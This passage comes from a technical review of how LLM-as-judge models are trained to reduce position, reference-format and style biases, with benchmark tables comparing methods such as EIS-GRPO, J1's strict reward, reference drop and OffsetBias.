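| Harder | 1.0 | 4 | +0.285 | +1.732 | +2.017 |
| Harder | 0.0 | 12 | −1.234 | −0.577 | −1.811 |

A reward of 1.0 is the lowest in the easier order and the highest in the harder one, but the joint term treats both cases the same. It therefore slightly reinforces the worst judgments in the easier order and reinforces the best judgments in the harder order far too little. The within-order term corrects both errors.

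The example depends partly on its intermediate rewards. J4R's actual reward is 1 for a right verdict, plus 0.5 if the format is correct or minus 0.5 if it isn't. If all the judgments are correctly formatted, only two rewards are possible, and the joint term can't encourage a wrong verdict. But the joint term can still undervalue a rare success. Suppose the judge is right 16 times out of 16 in one order and 1 time out of 16 in the other. The joint term gives that single success +0.94, the same as each of the 16 easy ones, while the within-order term adds 3.87.

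When Xu and colleagues trained the judge with the joint term alone, it was right in both orders on 49.14% of JudgeBench pairs both before and after training. Undervalued successes would explain slow learning, but it is less clear why the judge learned almost nothing.

### What linking changed

All the judges in this comparison started as CompassJudger-7B, an existing fine-tuned judge. The training set had about 10,000 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to a maths or reading-comprehension question. Xu and colleagues tested the judges on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs. The table gives consistent accuracy followed by consistency, both in percent.

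| Training | Training time | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | – | 49.14 / 68.86 | 37.69 / 68.58 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 1× | 52.00 / 73.43 | 41.34 / 75.52 |
| GRPO, duplicated orders, 16 judgments per prompt | 1× | 51.14 / 76.00 | 38.84 / 71.61 |
| GRPO, duplicated orders, 32 judgments per prompt | 2× | 51.71 / 77.71 | 42.01 / 77.95 |
| Joint term alone | 1× | 49.14 / 69.43 | 37.96 / 68.58 |
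| Linked orders (EIS-GRPO) | 1× | 56.86 / 81.14 | 45.04 / 80.51 |

Linking the orders beat balanced labels, where each pair appears only once, and both kinds of duplication on both benchmarks, even when duplication had twice the training time. The JudgeBench percentages correspond to these numbers of pairs, out of 350:

| Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Different answer picked after the swap |
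|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 69 | 109 |
| Balanced labels | 182 | 75 | 93 |
| Duplicated orders, 2× time | 181 | 91 | 78 |
| Linked orders | 199 | 85 | 66 |

Duplicating the orders produced 31 more consistent verdicts than the starting judge gave, but 22 of those were wrong. Linking produced 43 more, of which 27 were right.

Even so, training improved the judge's consistency much more than its accuracy. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy rose only from about 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. Someone who runs this judge once on each pair, in random order, would get barely more correct verdicts than before, although far fewer verdicts would depend on the order.

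On ReasoningJudgeBench, linked training reached a consistent accuracy of 40.66% with groups of 24 judgments per pair, 45.04% with 32, and 44.71% with 64. Ordinary GRPO with balanced labels and 32 judgments scored slightly above the 24-judgment result. Xu and colleagues attribute the jump from 24 to 32 to a stronger contrast between the two orders in larger groups, but it is odd that doubling the group to 64 brought no further gain. Some of the jump may be variation between training runs. If so, linked training's margin over balanced labels is also uncertain, because it is no larger than the jump.

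Two methods of training on another model's judgments lowered consistent accuracy on JudgeBench. It fell to 42.86% with supervised fine-tuning and to 46.57% with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text over another. Both methods used judgments by Llama-3.1-70B, which was right in both orders on 38.84% of ReasoningJudgeBench, about one point more than the 7B judge it was supposed to improve. Llama-3.1-70B is therefore a weak teacher for this task, and a better one might have given a different result.

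Linked training also improved a weaker starting model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 38.86% to 52.29% on JudgeBench. That model improved on three benchmarks outside reasoning too, including a gain from 72.40% to 76.47% on HHH Alignment. CompassJudger-7B, which was already good at judging chat, got worse at it. Its score on HHH Alignment fell from 83.26% to 77.83%, which is 12 fewer correct pairs out of 221, and its score on long answers to open questions fell from 70.00% to 67.69%. Its score on summaries rose by 2.68 points. Training on maths and logic seems to have reduced its ability to judge chat.

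The reward may be part of the difficulty with chat. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward for the verdict alone gives a judge little information about which criteria to apply when quality is subjective. Its method instead shows a copy of the judge the short reasons that human annotators wrote for their preferences, and that copy guides the judge word by word. ("Position" in the title means a word's place in the judge's text, not the order of the answers.) With a 30-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on chat from 74.07% under verdict-only training to 80.53%. On the maths part of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, verdict-only training did better, with 87.43% against 84.15%. EIS-GRPO changes how the two orders share credit, but its reward still comes from the verdict and its format.

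### No reward unless both orders are right

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places both orders of a pair in the same training batch. In the strict version of its reward, a judgment earns 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. The pairs are synthetic, with a known winner.

A little arithmetic shows why this should reduce position bias. Let p be the probability that the judge is right when the better answer comes first, and q the probability when it comes second. If the two judgments are independent, the expected strict reward is

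p × q

A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 is right half the time on average, as is one with p = q = 0.5. Ordinary rewards average the same for both, but the strict reward averages 0.09 for the first, biased judge and 0.25 for the second. Improving the biased judge slightly in its weak order raises the strict reward nine times as much as the same improvement in its strong order.

Unlike the joint term in EIS-GRPO, the strict reward does not help a judge that always answers "A". That judge is never right in both orders, so all its rewards are zero and it again learns nothing. To learn from the strict reward, a judge must be right at least occasionally in the weak order.

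Whitehouse and colleagues tested the reward on Llama-3.1-8B. PPE Correctness, the larger of the two benchmarks here, has 12,700 pairs on tasks with checkable answers. All results are percentages.

| Judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
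| Trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Trained on both orders, strict reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

Adding the second order to the data did not reduce flips on PPE, where the large sample makes the result hard to dismiss. The strict reward cut the flip rate there by 8.1 points. On JudgeBench, most of the reduction came from adding the second order, and the strict reward removed only about six more flips out of 350 pairs.

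As with J4R, the strict reward improved consistency. Accuracy on PPE, averaged over the two orders, was 58.8% without the reward and 58.3% with it. Order still had a strong effect on JudgeBench, where the judge trained with the strict reward scored 52.3% in one order and 64.6% in the other. Without the reward, the gap was about as large, but the higher score came in the opposite order.

In their main comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues report scores for the 8B judge that match the version trained without the strict reward. They also trained their 70B pairwise judge on both orders without that reward, so the evidence for the strict reward comes from a single model size.

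In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) adapted the idea to a judge that compares answers containing images. Their judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks those claims against the descriptions, and then evaluates and scores the answers. To test a judgment for position bias, they swap the two answers and all references to them in the judge's notes, and the judge rewrites only the evaluation and scores. It earns a consistency reward if it still prefers the same answer, and a separate reward for picking the right one.

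This takes less compute than repeating the whole judgment, but it can miss bias that arises early in the judgment. If the judge tends to describe the first answer more generously, the generous notes stay with that answer when it moves to second place. The judge then prefers it again and the check detects no bias, although a fresh run in the new order might have favoured the other answer.

Before Kumar and colleagues introduced the consistency reward, the model picked the first answer about twice as often as the second on training batches with balanced labels. Afterwards it picked them nearly equally often, but this comparison, like delta bias, measures only the net preference for one position. They don't report a finished judge trained without the reward, so how much it contributed to the final accuracy of 77.0% on their main benchmark is unknown. Their training is also relevant to J4R's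 failed run with the joint term alone. Kumar and colleagues computed advantages only from the pooled rewards of both orders, without a within-order term, and their judge still learned. However, they also left out the division by the standard deviation and used a different reward, so the two experiments don't conflict directly.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Position bias can't arise if the judge never sees two answers together. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which reads the question and one answer and scores the answer from 0 to 10. They split each training pair into two prompts and rewarded the judge when the better answer received the higher score, so they only needed to know which answer in each pair was better, not what score each deserved.

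The drawback of pointwise judges is that they score each response separately and can give two responses the same score, whereas a pairwise judge can be required to pick a winner. The table compares ties for pointwise judges with flips for pairwise judges, because neither a tie nor a flip gives a dependable winner. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | PPE: right | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
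|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, strict reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| 8B pointwise, prompted only | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| 8B pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| 70B pairwise, trained on both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| 70B pointwise, trained | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

A pairwise judge is counted as right only if its verdict is correct in both orders. When the untrained 8B model scored each answer separately, it did about as well as the best pairwise 8B judge did after training with the strict reward and all the training before that. Training this pointwise judge then added about 11 points on each benchmark.

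Part of this lead comes from the strict standard for pairwise judges. If a coin toss settles the ties, the trained 8B pointwise judge is right on 58.5% of PPE pairs, nearly the same as the 58.3% that the pairwise judge with the strict reward averages over the two orders. At 70B the pairwise judge is slightly ahead, with 72.6% against 71.9% on PPE and 70.8% against 68.3% on JudgeBench. Pointwise scoring removes the dependence on order, but the larger model seems to benefit from getting both answers at once.

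That fits with how a pointwise judge works, since it has to notice a missing step without seeing the other answer that includes it. Whitehouse and colleagues found that their pairwise judge separated good and bad answers by wider score gaps when they had it write scores, and they think fine distinctions are harder to learn from one answer at a time. Averaging the scores from several runs made ties rarer but took more computation. Ties are visible once both scores are in, whereas detecting a flip requires running the judge again with the answers swapped.

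A judge may also give answer A the higher score when it reads the answers separately, then prefer answer B in a direct comparison. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both this inconsistency and the effects of order, length and formatting by training an 8B model in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to apply explicit criteria. DPO then taught it to prefer a stronger judge's verdict to a weaker judge's, using examples with changes to order, length or layout. The last stage used GRPO on both scoring and comparison.

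After training, FairJudge's scores and comparisons agreed on 65.52% of cases, up from 60.59% for the model it started from. The gain may be modest because the published reward checks each score and each verdict against reference scores but doesn't compare the judge's scores with its verdicts. A judge can therefore improve its reward by becoming more accurate at scoring and comparing separately, and agreement improves only as a by-product.

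Yang and colleagues don't report how often FairJudge's verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Leaving out the DPO stage lowered agreement with human labels from 76.83% to 75.70%, which suggests the stage is useful but doesn't show that it reduced position bias.

### Reinforcement learning without a link between orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that rewarding right verdicts isn't enough to remove position bias, even though a judge that relies on position will often be wrong. They tested five judges on six benchmarks with the answers in one fixed order, in the reverse order, and in a random mixture. The table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions. The last column is the gap between a judge's best and worst results across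 the three arrangements, averaged over all six benchmarks.

| Judge | Training | One order | Reverse order | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Reinforcement learning | 29.6% | 75.8% | 22.08 points |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen 2.5 | Reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 50.4% | 4.58 points |
| RM-R1-7B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | Reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 54.7% | 6.15 points |
| Rubric-RM | Supervised only | 70.8% | 67.2% | 2.47 points |
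| Rubric-ARM | Supervised, then reinforcement learning with shuffled orders | 71.8% | 71.0% | 1.27 points |

RRM-7B would look like a good judge of instruction-following if it were tested in only one of the two orders. Averaged over both, its accuracy was 52.7%, hardly better than chance. On another benchmark, IFBench, its accuracy was 30.2% in one order and 74.2% in the other.

These gaps set a minimum for the number of flips. If accuracy differs by 46.2 points between the orders, the judge must have changed its pick on at least 46.2% of the pairs. A small gap can still hide many flips, because flips toward the correct answer cancel out flips away from it. The J1 judge trained on both orders had a PPE accuracy of 59.2% in one order and 58.4% in the other, yet 36.8% of its verdicts flipped. Rubric-ARM's average gap of 1.27 points therefore rules out a strong net lean toward one position,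 but it doesn't show how often its verdicts flipped.

In Rubric-ARM, one model reads only the question and writes a list of criteria, and a second model applies the list to both answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute its stability to randomizing the order of the answers during reinforcement learning, but they don't compare it with a version trained without shuffling. Rubric-RM, which also writes criteria first but had no reinforcement learning, has the second-smallest gap, so setting the criteria before the judge sees the answers may account for much of this stability.

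J4R's tests also show that a more accurate judge can be less resistant to position. RM-R1-32B, a larger judge trained by reinforcement learning, was right in both orders on 46.39% of ReasoningJudgeBench, close to J4R's 45.04%, but its consistency was only 66.35%, against about 81% for J4R. These figures imply that its accuracy in a single run, averaged over the two orders, is about 63%, well above J4R's 55%. It loses most of that lead when it has to be right in both orders, because about a third of its verdicts change with the order.

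Xu, Liu and colleagues still judge each pair of answers in both orders when they use Rubric-ARM to train other models. For DPO, they keep only the pairs where the same answer wins both times. For reinforcement learning, they average the rewards from the two orders, so an answer that wins in only one order gets half a point.

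## Training with and without reference answers

A judge that lacks the relevant facts can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request to sort seven companies into cloud-software and semiconductor firms. One answer got most of its labels right but contradicted itself about Intel and AMD. The other falsely stated that Intel and AMD are mainly cloud-software companies. Without a reference answer, JudgeLM scored the first answer 2 and the second 8. After training with references, and with a correct classification in the prompt, it scored them 8 and 3.

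### Reference support and prompt-format bias

Zhu and colleagues call training with reference answers "reference support". The prompt has a reference answer between the question and the two candidate answers, and it instructs the judge to base its ratings on that answer. The references come from the same public datasets as the questions. GPT-4 judged every pair a second time with the reference in the prompt, and its judgment changed for most pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a repeat run without the reference would have measured.

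Judges are likely to receive prompts both with and without reference answers. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that 13 of 27 default judge configurations from eight vendors of evaluation software supply a reference.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate prompt-format bias with two answers to a request for a sentence describing the Mona Lisa. The long answer repeats facts about the painting's history and then gives advice about pets. The short one says only that Leonardo da Vinci made the painting. The table lists the long answer's score first.

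| Training | Prompt without a reference | Prompt with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 4, 7 | 8, 2 |
| With references | 2, 1 | 5, 7 |
| With reference drop | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |

The first two judges each pick the short answer on the kind of prompt they were trained on and the rambling answer on the other kind. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a judge learns to rely on its own knowledge when trained without references and on the reference when trained with one.

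### Reference drop, step by step

Reference drop mixes the two kinds of prompt in one training run:

1. GPT-4 judges each pair twice, once with the reference and once without, and the developer stores both judgments.
2. When a pair comes up in training, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. The published training command sets this to 0.5, so both outcomes are equally likely.
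3. On one outcome, the judge trains on the prompt with the reference, and its target is the judgment GPT-4 made with the reference.
4. On the other, the program uses the prompt without the reference, and the target is the judgment GPT-4 made without it.

The program swaps the two answers independently of dropping the reference and with the same probability, so about a quarter of the training prompts have each combination of answer order and reference format. If it makes these random choices again on each of the three passes through the data, about three quarters of the pairs will appear both with and without their reference.

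The change of target in the fourth step matters because the old judgment may depend on the deleted reference. A puzzle in Zhu and colleagues' paper shows the problem. It asks how many birds are left in a tree after someone shoots one of the five. If the reference says that the others flew away, JudgeLM gives "none" a 10 and "four" a 3, and its reasons mention what the reference suggests. If training deleted the reference but kept this judgment as the target, the judge would learn to cite a reference that isn't there.

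Training on the scores would cause problems even without the reasons. Suppose the references for similar puzzles support the literal answer 70% of the time. Without the references, nearly identical prompts have conflicting labels, and the judge minimises its loss by giving the literal answer a 70% chance of winning. It learns how often the reference writers took such puzzles literally, but not how to judge a particular puzzle.

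Using GPT-4's second judgment also has a drawback, because GPT-4 makes more mistakes without a reference, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' maths test. For questions the judge could work out by itself, the judgment made with the reference would often be the better target, even on a prompt without one. Hong and colleagues use a similar method, in which a copy of their judge that has seen the annotators' reasons guides the judge being trained. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of target.

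A similar, older method in speech recognition avoids this difficulty because the target never has to change. In *Contextual Speech Recognition with Difficult Negative Training Examples* (2018), a recogniser receives a list of phrases the speaker is likely to use, such as names of contacts, and the correct transcript is the same with or without the list. Training with a list every time made the recogniser worse at transcribing speech without one. Leaving the list out of 5% of training examples reduced the problem, and leaving it out of 30% reduced it further, with little harm when a list was available. This suggests that a threshold well below 0.5 might be enough for a judge, but Zhu and colleagues report no results for other values.

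### The ablation on 3,500 examples

To test reference drop, Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 3,500 examples in three ways, none of which used swaps. They evaluated each version on the 5,000 validation pairs, with and without references. Figures are percentages, except delta bias, which is in percentage points.

| Trained | Tested | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second | Delta bias |
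|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | Without | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
| With references | Without | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 | 5.71 | 15.18 |
| Reference drop | Without | 76.86 | 77.13 | 17.30 | 5.57 | 11.73 |
| Without references | With | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 | 2.81 | 26.63 |
| With references | With | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 | 7.22 | 4.33 |
| Reference drop | With | 80.35 | 81.24 | 11.48 | 7.28 | 4.20 |

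The fairest way to measure prompt-format bias is to compare judges on the same test prompts. When the prompt includes a reference, the judge trained without references scores 7 points lower on agreement and 13 points lower on consistency than the judge trained with them. It also does worse than it did without a reference in the prompt. Its unstable verdicts favour the first answer by about ten to one. The reference sits just above the first answer, so this may be related to Zarei and colleagues' finding that judges comparing summaries usually favoured the one next to the article.

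There is almost no bias in the other direction. On prompts without a reference, the judge trained with references scores 0.18 points lower on agreement (9 pairs out of 5,000) and 0.05 points lower on consistency than the judge trained without them. Its agreement falls from 80.15% to 75.69% without the reference, but the other judge does hardly any better on the same prompts, so the fall comes almost entirely from losing the reference rather than from the unfamiliar prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe the bias as running both ways, and the Mona Lisa example fits this, but their overall results support only one direction.

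*Prometheus 2* (2024), which trained judges to score single answers using references, gives similar evidence. Without references, its 7B judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.403 and 0.425 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.310 and 0.374 for the Mistral model of the same size without this training. Removing the reference lowered the correlation for all the judges, including GPT-4, which had no special training on either format.

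Training with references, whether or not some are dropped, therefore removes the large failure in the table. Reference drop also improves results on prompts without a reference. On those prompts, the judge trained with reference drop beats even the judge trained only without references, by about 50 pairs on agreement and 184 on consistency, although only about half of its training prompts lacked a reference if the threshold was 0.5. Learning from verdicts made with references may carry over to prompts without them.

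These results come from one small model, with no error bars. With 5,000 test pairs, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling alone, so a one-point gain is weak evidence. The gain in consistency is too large for sampling error to explain, but a second training run might still give a different result.

Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on LLaMA-7B. When tested with references, the model trained with reference support reached 75.15% agreement and 74.08% consistency, and the one trained with reference drop reached 75.93% and 74.77%. The researchers don't report results for reference drop alone on prompts without references, where it had helped the other model. On those prompts, training with all the methods together gave 75.01% agreement and 76.28% consistency, compared with 72.41% and 73.50% for swaps alone, so seeing references in training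 seems to have helped LLaMA-7B too.

But the benefit on prompts without references may not last as the dataset grows. With 100,000 examples, the finished models at all three sizes agreed with GPT-4 less often on such prompts than plain models did. No other group appears to have published a replication of reference drop at either dataset size.

### What the finished judges do with a reference

The JudgeLM models can judge with or without a reference answer, and the larger ones gain less from having one, probably because they already know more of the facts. Adding a reference raises agreement by 2.97 points for the 7B model, 1.14 for the 13B and 0.29 for the 33B. However, Zhu and colleagues treat judging with and without references as separate sub-benchmarks. If the correct verdicts differ between them, these gains reflect changes in both the judge's verdicts and the labels.

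The scores with references may also be inflated because the reference was in the pool of 12 answers that supplied the pairs. If all 12 were equally likely to be drawn, the reference is one of the two candidates in a sixth of the pairs. When the prompt shows the reference, the judge can decide those pairs by recognizing the candidate that matches it.

Other judges got worse when Zhu and colleagues gave them references:

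| Judge | Agreement without | Agreement with | Consistency without | Consistency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 68.61% | 63.77% | 74.78% | 55.39% |
| Auto-J-13B | 74.86% | 72.90% | 84.34% | 82.84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.83% | 71.46% | 68.89% | 62.94% |

PandaLM's 19-point loss in consistency probably comes partly from prompt-format bias and partly from the extra text itself, which a weaker model may not use well. GPT-3.5 also lost 6 points, even though it is a prompted judge with no training on either format.

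Reference drop doesn't prepare a judge for every way of presenting a reference. When Zhu and colleagues placed the reference inside a 50-word paragraph, the 33B model's agreement fell from 89.32% to 87.78%, and with a 400-word paragraph it was 85.59%. Both are below the 89.03% it reached with no reference. The model can still find the answer in the paragraph much of the time, but a developer who has retrieved documents instead of clean references may get better results by leaving the documents out.

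### Wrong references

In the bird puzzle, JudgeLM gives "four" a 10 and "none" a 1 when the reference answer is four. With the other reference, the scores are 3 and 10. Zhu and colleagues present this as a feature, since users can change what the judge prefers without retraining it, by writing a different reference. But an error in the reference can also cause an error in the verdict. Agreement with GPT-4 may not reveal the error if GPT-4 was given the same faulty reference when it made the label. Zhu and colleagues checked the validation labels by hand, but they don't report a test with deliberately wrong references.

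*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 13 prompted judges. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer and counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference given. Half the candidate answers matched the wrong reference and half matched the original one. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type.

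| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so Llama's 36.2% means that it often accepted the answer it believed to be true and rejected the one that matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues chose wrong references that matched a judge's own mistaken belief, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a reference they didn't disagree with.

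Prompting helped only partly. Stronger instructions to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2 points, but with more plausible wrong references, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on why the reference and the judge disagree. If the reference is newer than the judge's training data, the judge should follow it. If someone copied the wrong answer into the dataset, a judge that ignores the reference gives the better verdict. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference, so it would also accept nearly all of these wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training, but they haven't tried it. JudgeLM's data may contain few useful examples of this kind, because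 GPT-4 wrote the target judgments and may itself have gone against some references.

### One-sided references

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) considers financial models that two or three professionals built independently for the same company. If one analyst's model is used to grade another's, every difference in the revenue forecast or the discount rate counts as an error, even when both estimates are defensible.

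*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how a reference summary affects a prompted judge that looks for factual errors in news summaries. The judge checked 632 sentences, about half of which contained an error. When it saw the original article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. When it also saw a correct human-written summary, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but 70% of the correct ones. This is probably because the human summary left out many true details, which the judge treated as unsupported even though the article contained them.

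On questions with a single correct answer, the effect was the opposite. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers left alone, was 0.852 when the judge had the relevant background text and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead. Part of the difference arises because a right answer to such a question repeats the reference. But the judge also flagged slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference answer, 88% compared with 85%.

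The harm on summaries may not carry over fully to pairwise judging. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 prompted judges references written by GPT-4o and tested them on five sets of human preferences, mostly about open-ended tasks. The references raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%, and accuracy on a set of summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. When a reference omits a true detail, a judge that flags individual sentences can wrongly flag any sentence that includes it. In a pairwise comparison, the omission can count against both answers, so it changes the verdict only if one answer includes more such details than the other.

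The prompt needs to include instructions for using the reference. With an older prompt that had the same GPT-4o references but little explanation of them, the average was only 74.0%. The new prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and discourage content that goes beyond it. Weaker judges gained most, as with JudgeLM. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose from 85.6% to 85.9%.

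### References the judge writes itself

When no reference is available, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This may keep a persuasive candidate answer from influencing the judge's solution, though it gives the judge no new information. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their J1 judges learned during training to compare answers with references they generated themselves.

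*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference already does something similar when a question has one right answer. In its model, the judge silently solves the question and accepts the candidate if the two answers match. Suppose the judge solves a share c of the questions and there are k possible answers. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers and are independent of the candidate's, then

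P(accepts a right answer) = c

P(accepts a wrong answer) = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options, a judge that solves 70% of the questions accepts 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If it solves only 40%, the figures are 40% and 20%. In both cases, the judge accepts too few answers overall, unless most of the candidate answers are wrong.

Language model judges often accept more answers than are correct. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 prompted judges mark answers one at a time as correct or incorrect. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share of answers each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The judges may make the same mistakes as the models they judge, or the candidate's reasoning may sway them while they work through the question themselves.

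Lin and colleagues then showed each judge its own earlier answer as the reference. This tied its verdicts much more closely to whether it could solve the question itself. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it rose from 0.28 to 0.57, controlling for whether the candidate answer was correct. On that benchmark, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one because the two don't match. They expect the 50% threshold to differ between datasets.

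In tests by Shi and colleagues, the source of the reference made little difference. With the older prompt, average accuracy was 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with one the judge had written and 74.0% with one from GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals extend more than a point in each direction, so the three results aren't clearly different. They don't report results for self-written references with their better prompt, where the quality of the reference might matter more.

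The researchers compared stronger and weaker references in training. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the references, then trained it on its own verdicts about its answers, which it made with or without access to the references. The table gives its scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Source of references | Stage | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | After imitation | 53.9 | 42.2 |
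| DeepSeek-V3 | Verdicts without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Verdicts with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After imitation | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Verdicts without references | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Verdicts with references | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Showing the judge the references helped with both sources. The model finished nearly 29 points lower on AlpacaEval with the weaker references than with the stronger ones, but 25 points of that gap were already there after the imitation stage, before the model had judged anything. The final scores on Arena-Hard are almost equal. In this experiment, weak references hurt the model mostly as examples to imitate and much less as standards for the judge.

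## Training on wrong answers that look better

A judge can have all the relevant facts and still pick the worse answer because it looks more impressive. Swapping doesn't correct this. To address it, several groups have added training pairs in which the better-looking answer is wrong.

### Length and style in ordinary preference data

Preference data consists of answer pairs in which people or a stronger model have marked the better one. Park and colleagues examined the training sets of existing judges and found that the preferred answer was more often the longer one. They attribute this to GPT-4, which wrote most of the preferred answers and tends to write at length. Because the better answer in such data is usually also longer and sounds like GPT-4, a judge can lower its training loss by learning to favor quality, length or GPT-4's style.

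Other features can mislead a judge in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers use to train reward models that output a score instead of text. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then wrote pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. On these pairs, the models tended to favour the added features (an average correlation of +0.36 with their choices), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12).

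A judge may also favour the style of a more capable model. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), judges compared a right and a wrong answer to the same maths question. They were much more accurate when the right answer came from the model that was generally better at the task. This may be because stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong, but questions that only the weaker model gets right may also be unusually hard to judge.

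### How OffsetBias builds its pairs

Park and colleagues built their dataset, OffsetBias, using two methods. One comes from LLMBar, the instruction-following test that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers. Zeng and colleagues made 100 of them, the "Natural" set, by editing existing preference data until one answer was objectively better. They designed the other 319 to mislead judges, discarding candidates that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right and checking every remaining pair by hand. In a sample of 80 pairs from the whole test, two experts agreed on 94%.

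Many of LLMBar's misleading answers are good answers to a different question. Park and colleagues produce training pairs the same way, which they call the off-topic method:

1. GPT-4 rewrites an instruction so that it looks similar but calls for a different answer.
2. GPT-4 checks that the two instructions really ask for different things.
3. GPT-3.5 answers the original instruction, or the developers take an existing reference answer. This is the good answer.
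4. GPT-4 answers the rewritten instruction. This is the bad answer.

In one example, the original instruction is to list ten things people can do to conserve energy. The good answer is a plain list with items such as "Wash clothes in cold water". GPT-4 changed the instruction to listing ten ways households can reduce water usage. Its answer to the new instruction is more than four times as long, with a short title and an explanation for each tip. A few of the tips, such as taking shorter showers, would also save energy. But most, including the advice on mulch and rain barrels, don't address the original instruction, so the training label marks the short list as better.

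In the erroneous method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original instruction but deliberately includes a fault. The model may state a false fact, omit necessary points, add irrelevant material or answer something other than what was asked. It first explains why the answer will seem correct and then writes it. GPT-4 then checks that each answer is wrong. For a question about creating an online store, GPT-4 gave sensible advice on platforms, payments and marketing, but began by falsely saying that the owner needs a physical shop.

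Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular bias, but they couldn't get the difficulty right. They then specified only the error and relied on GPT-4's usual style for the misleading features.

They then removed pairs as too easy if both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data picked the right answer. This filter and the quality checks together removed about 60% of the candidates. Of the final 8,504 pairs, 3,062 came from the off-topic method and 5,442 from the erroneous method.

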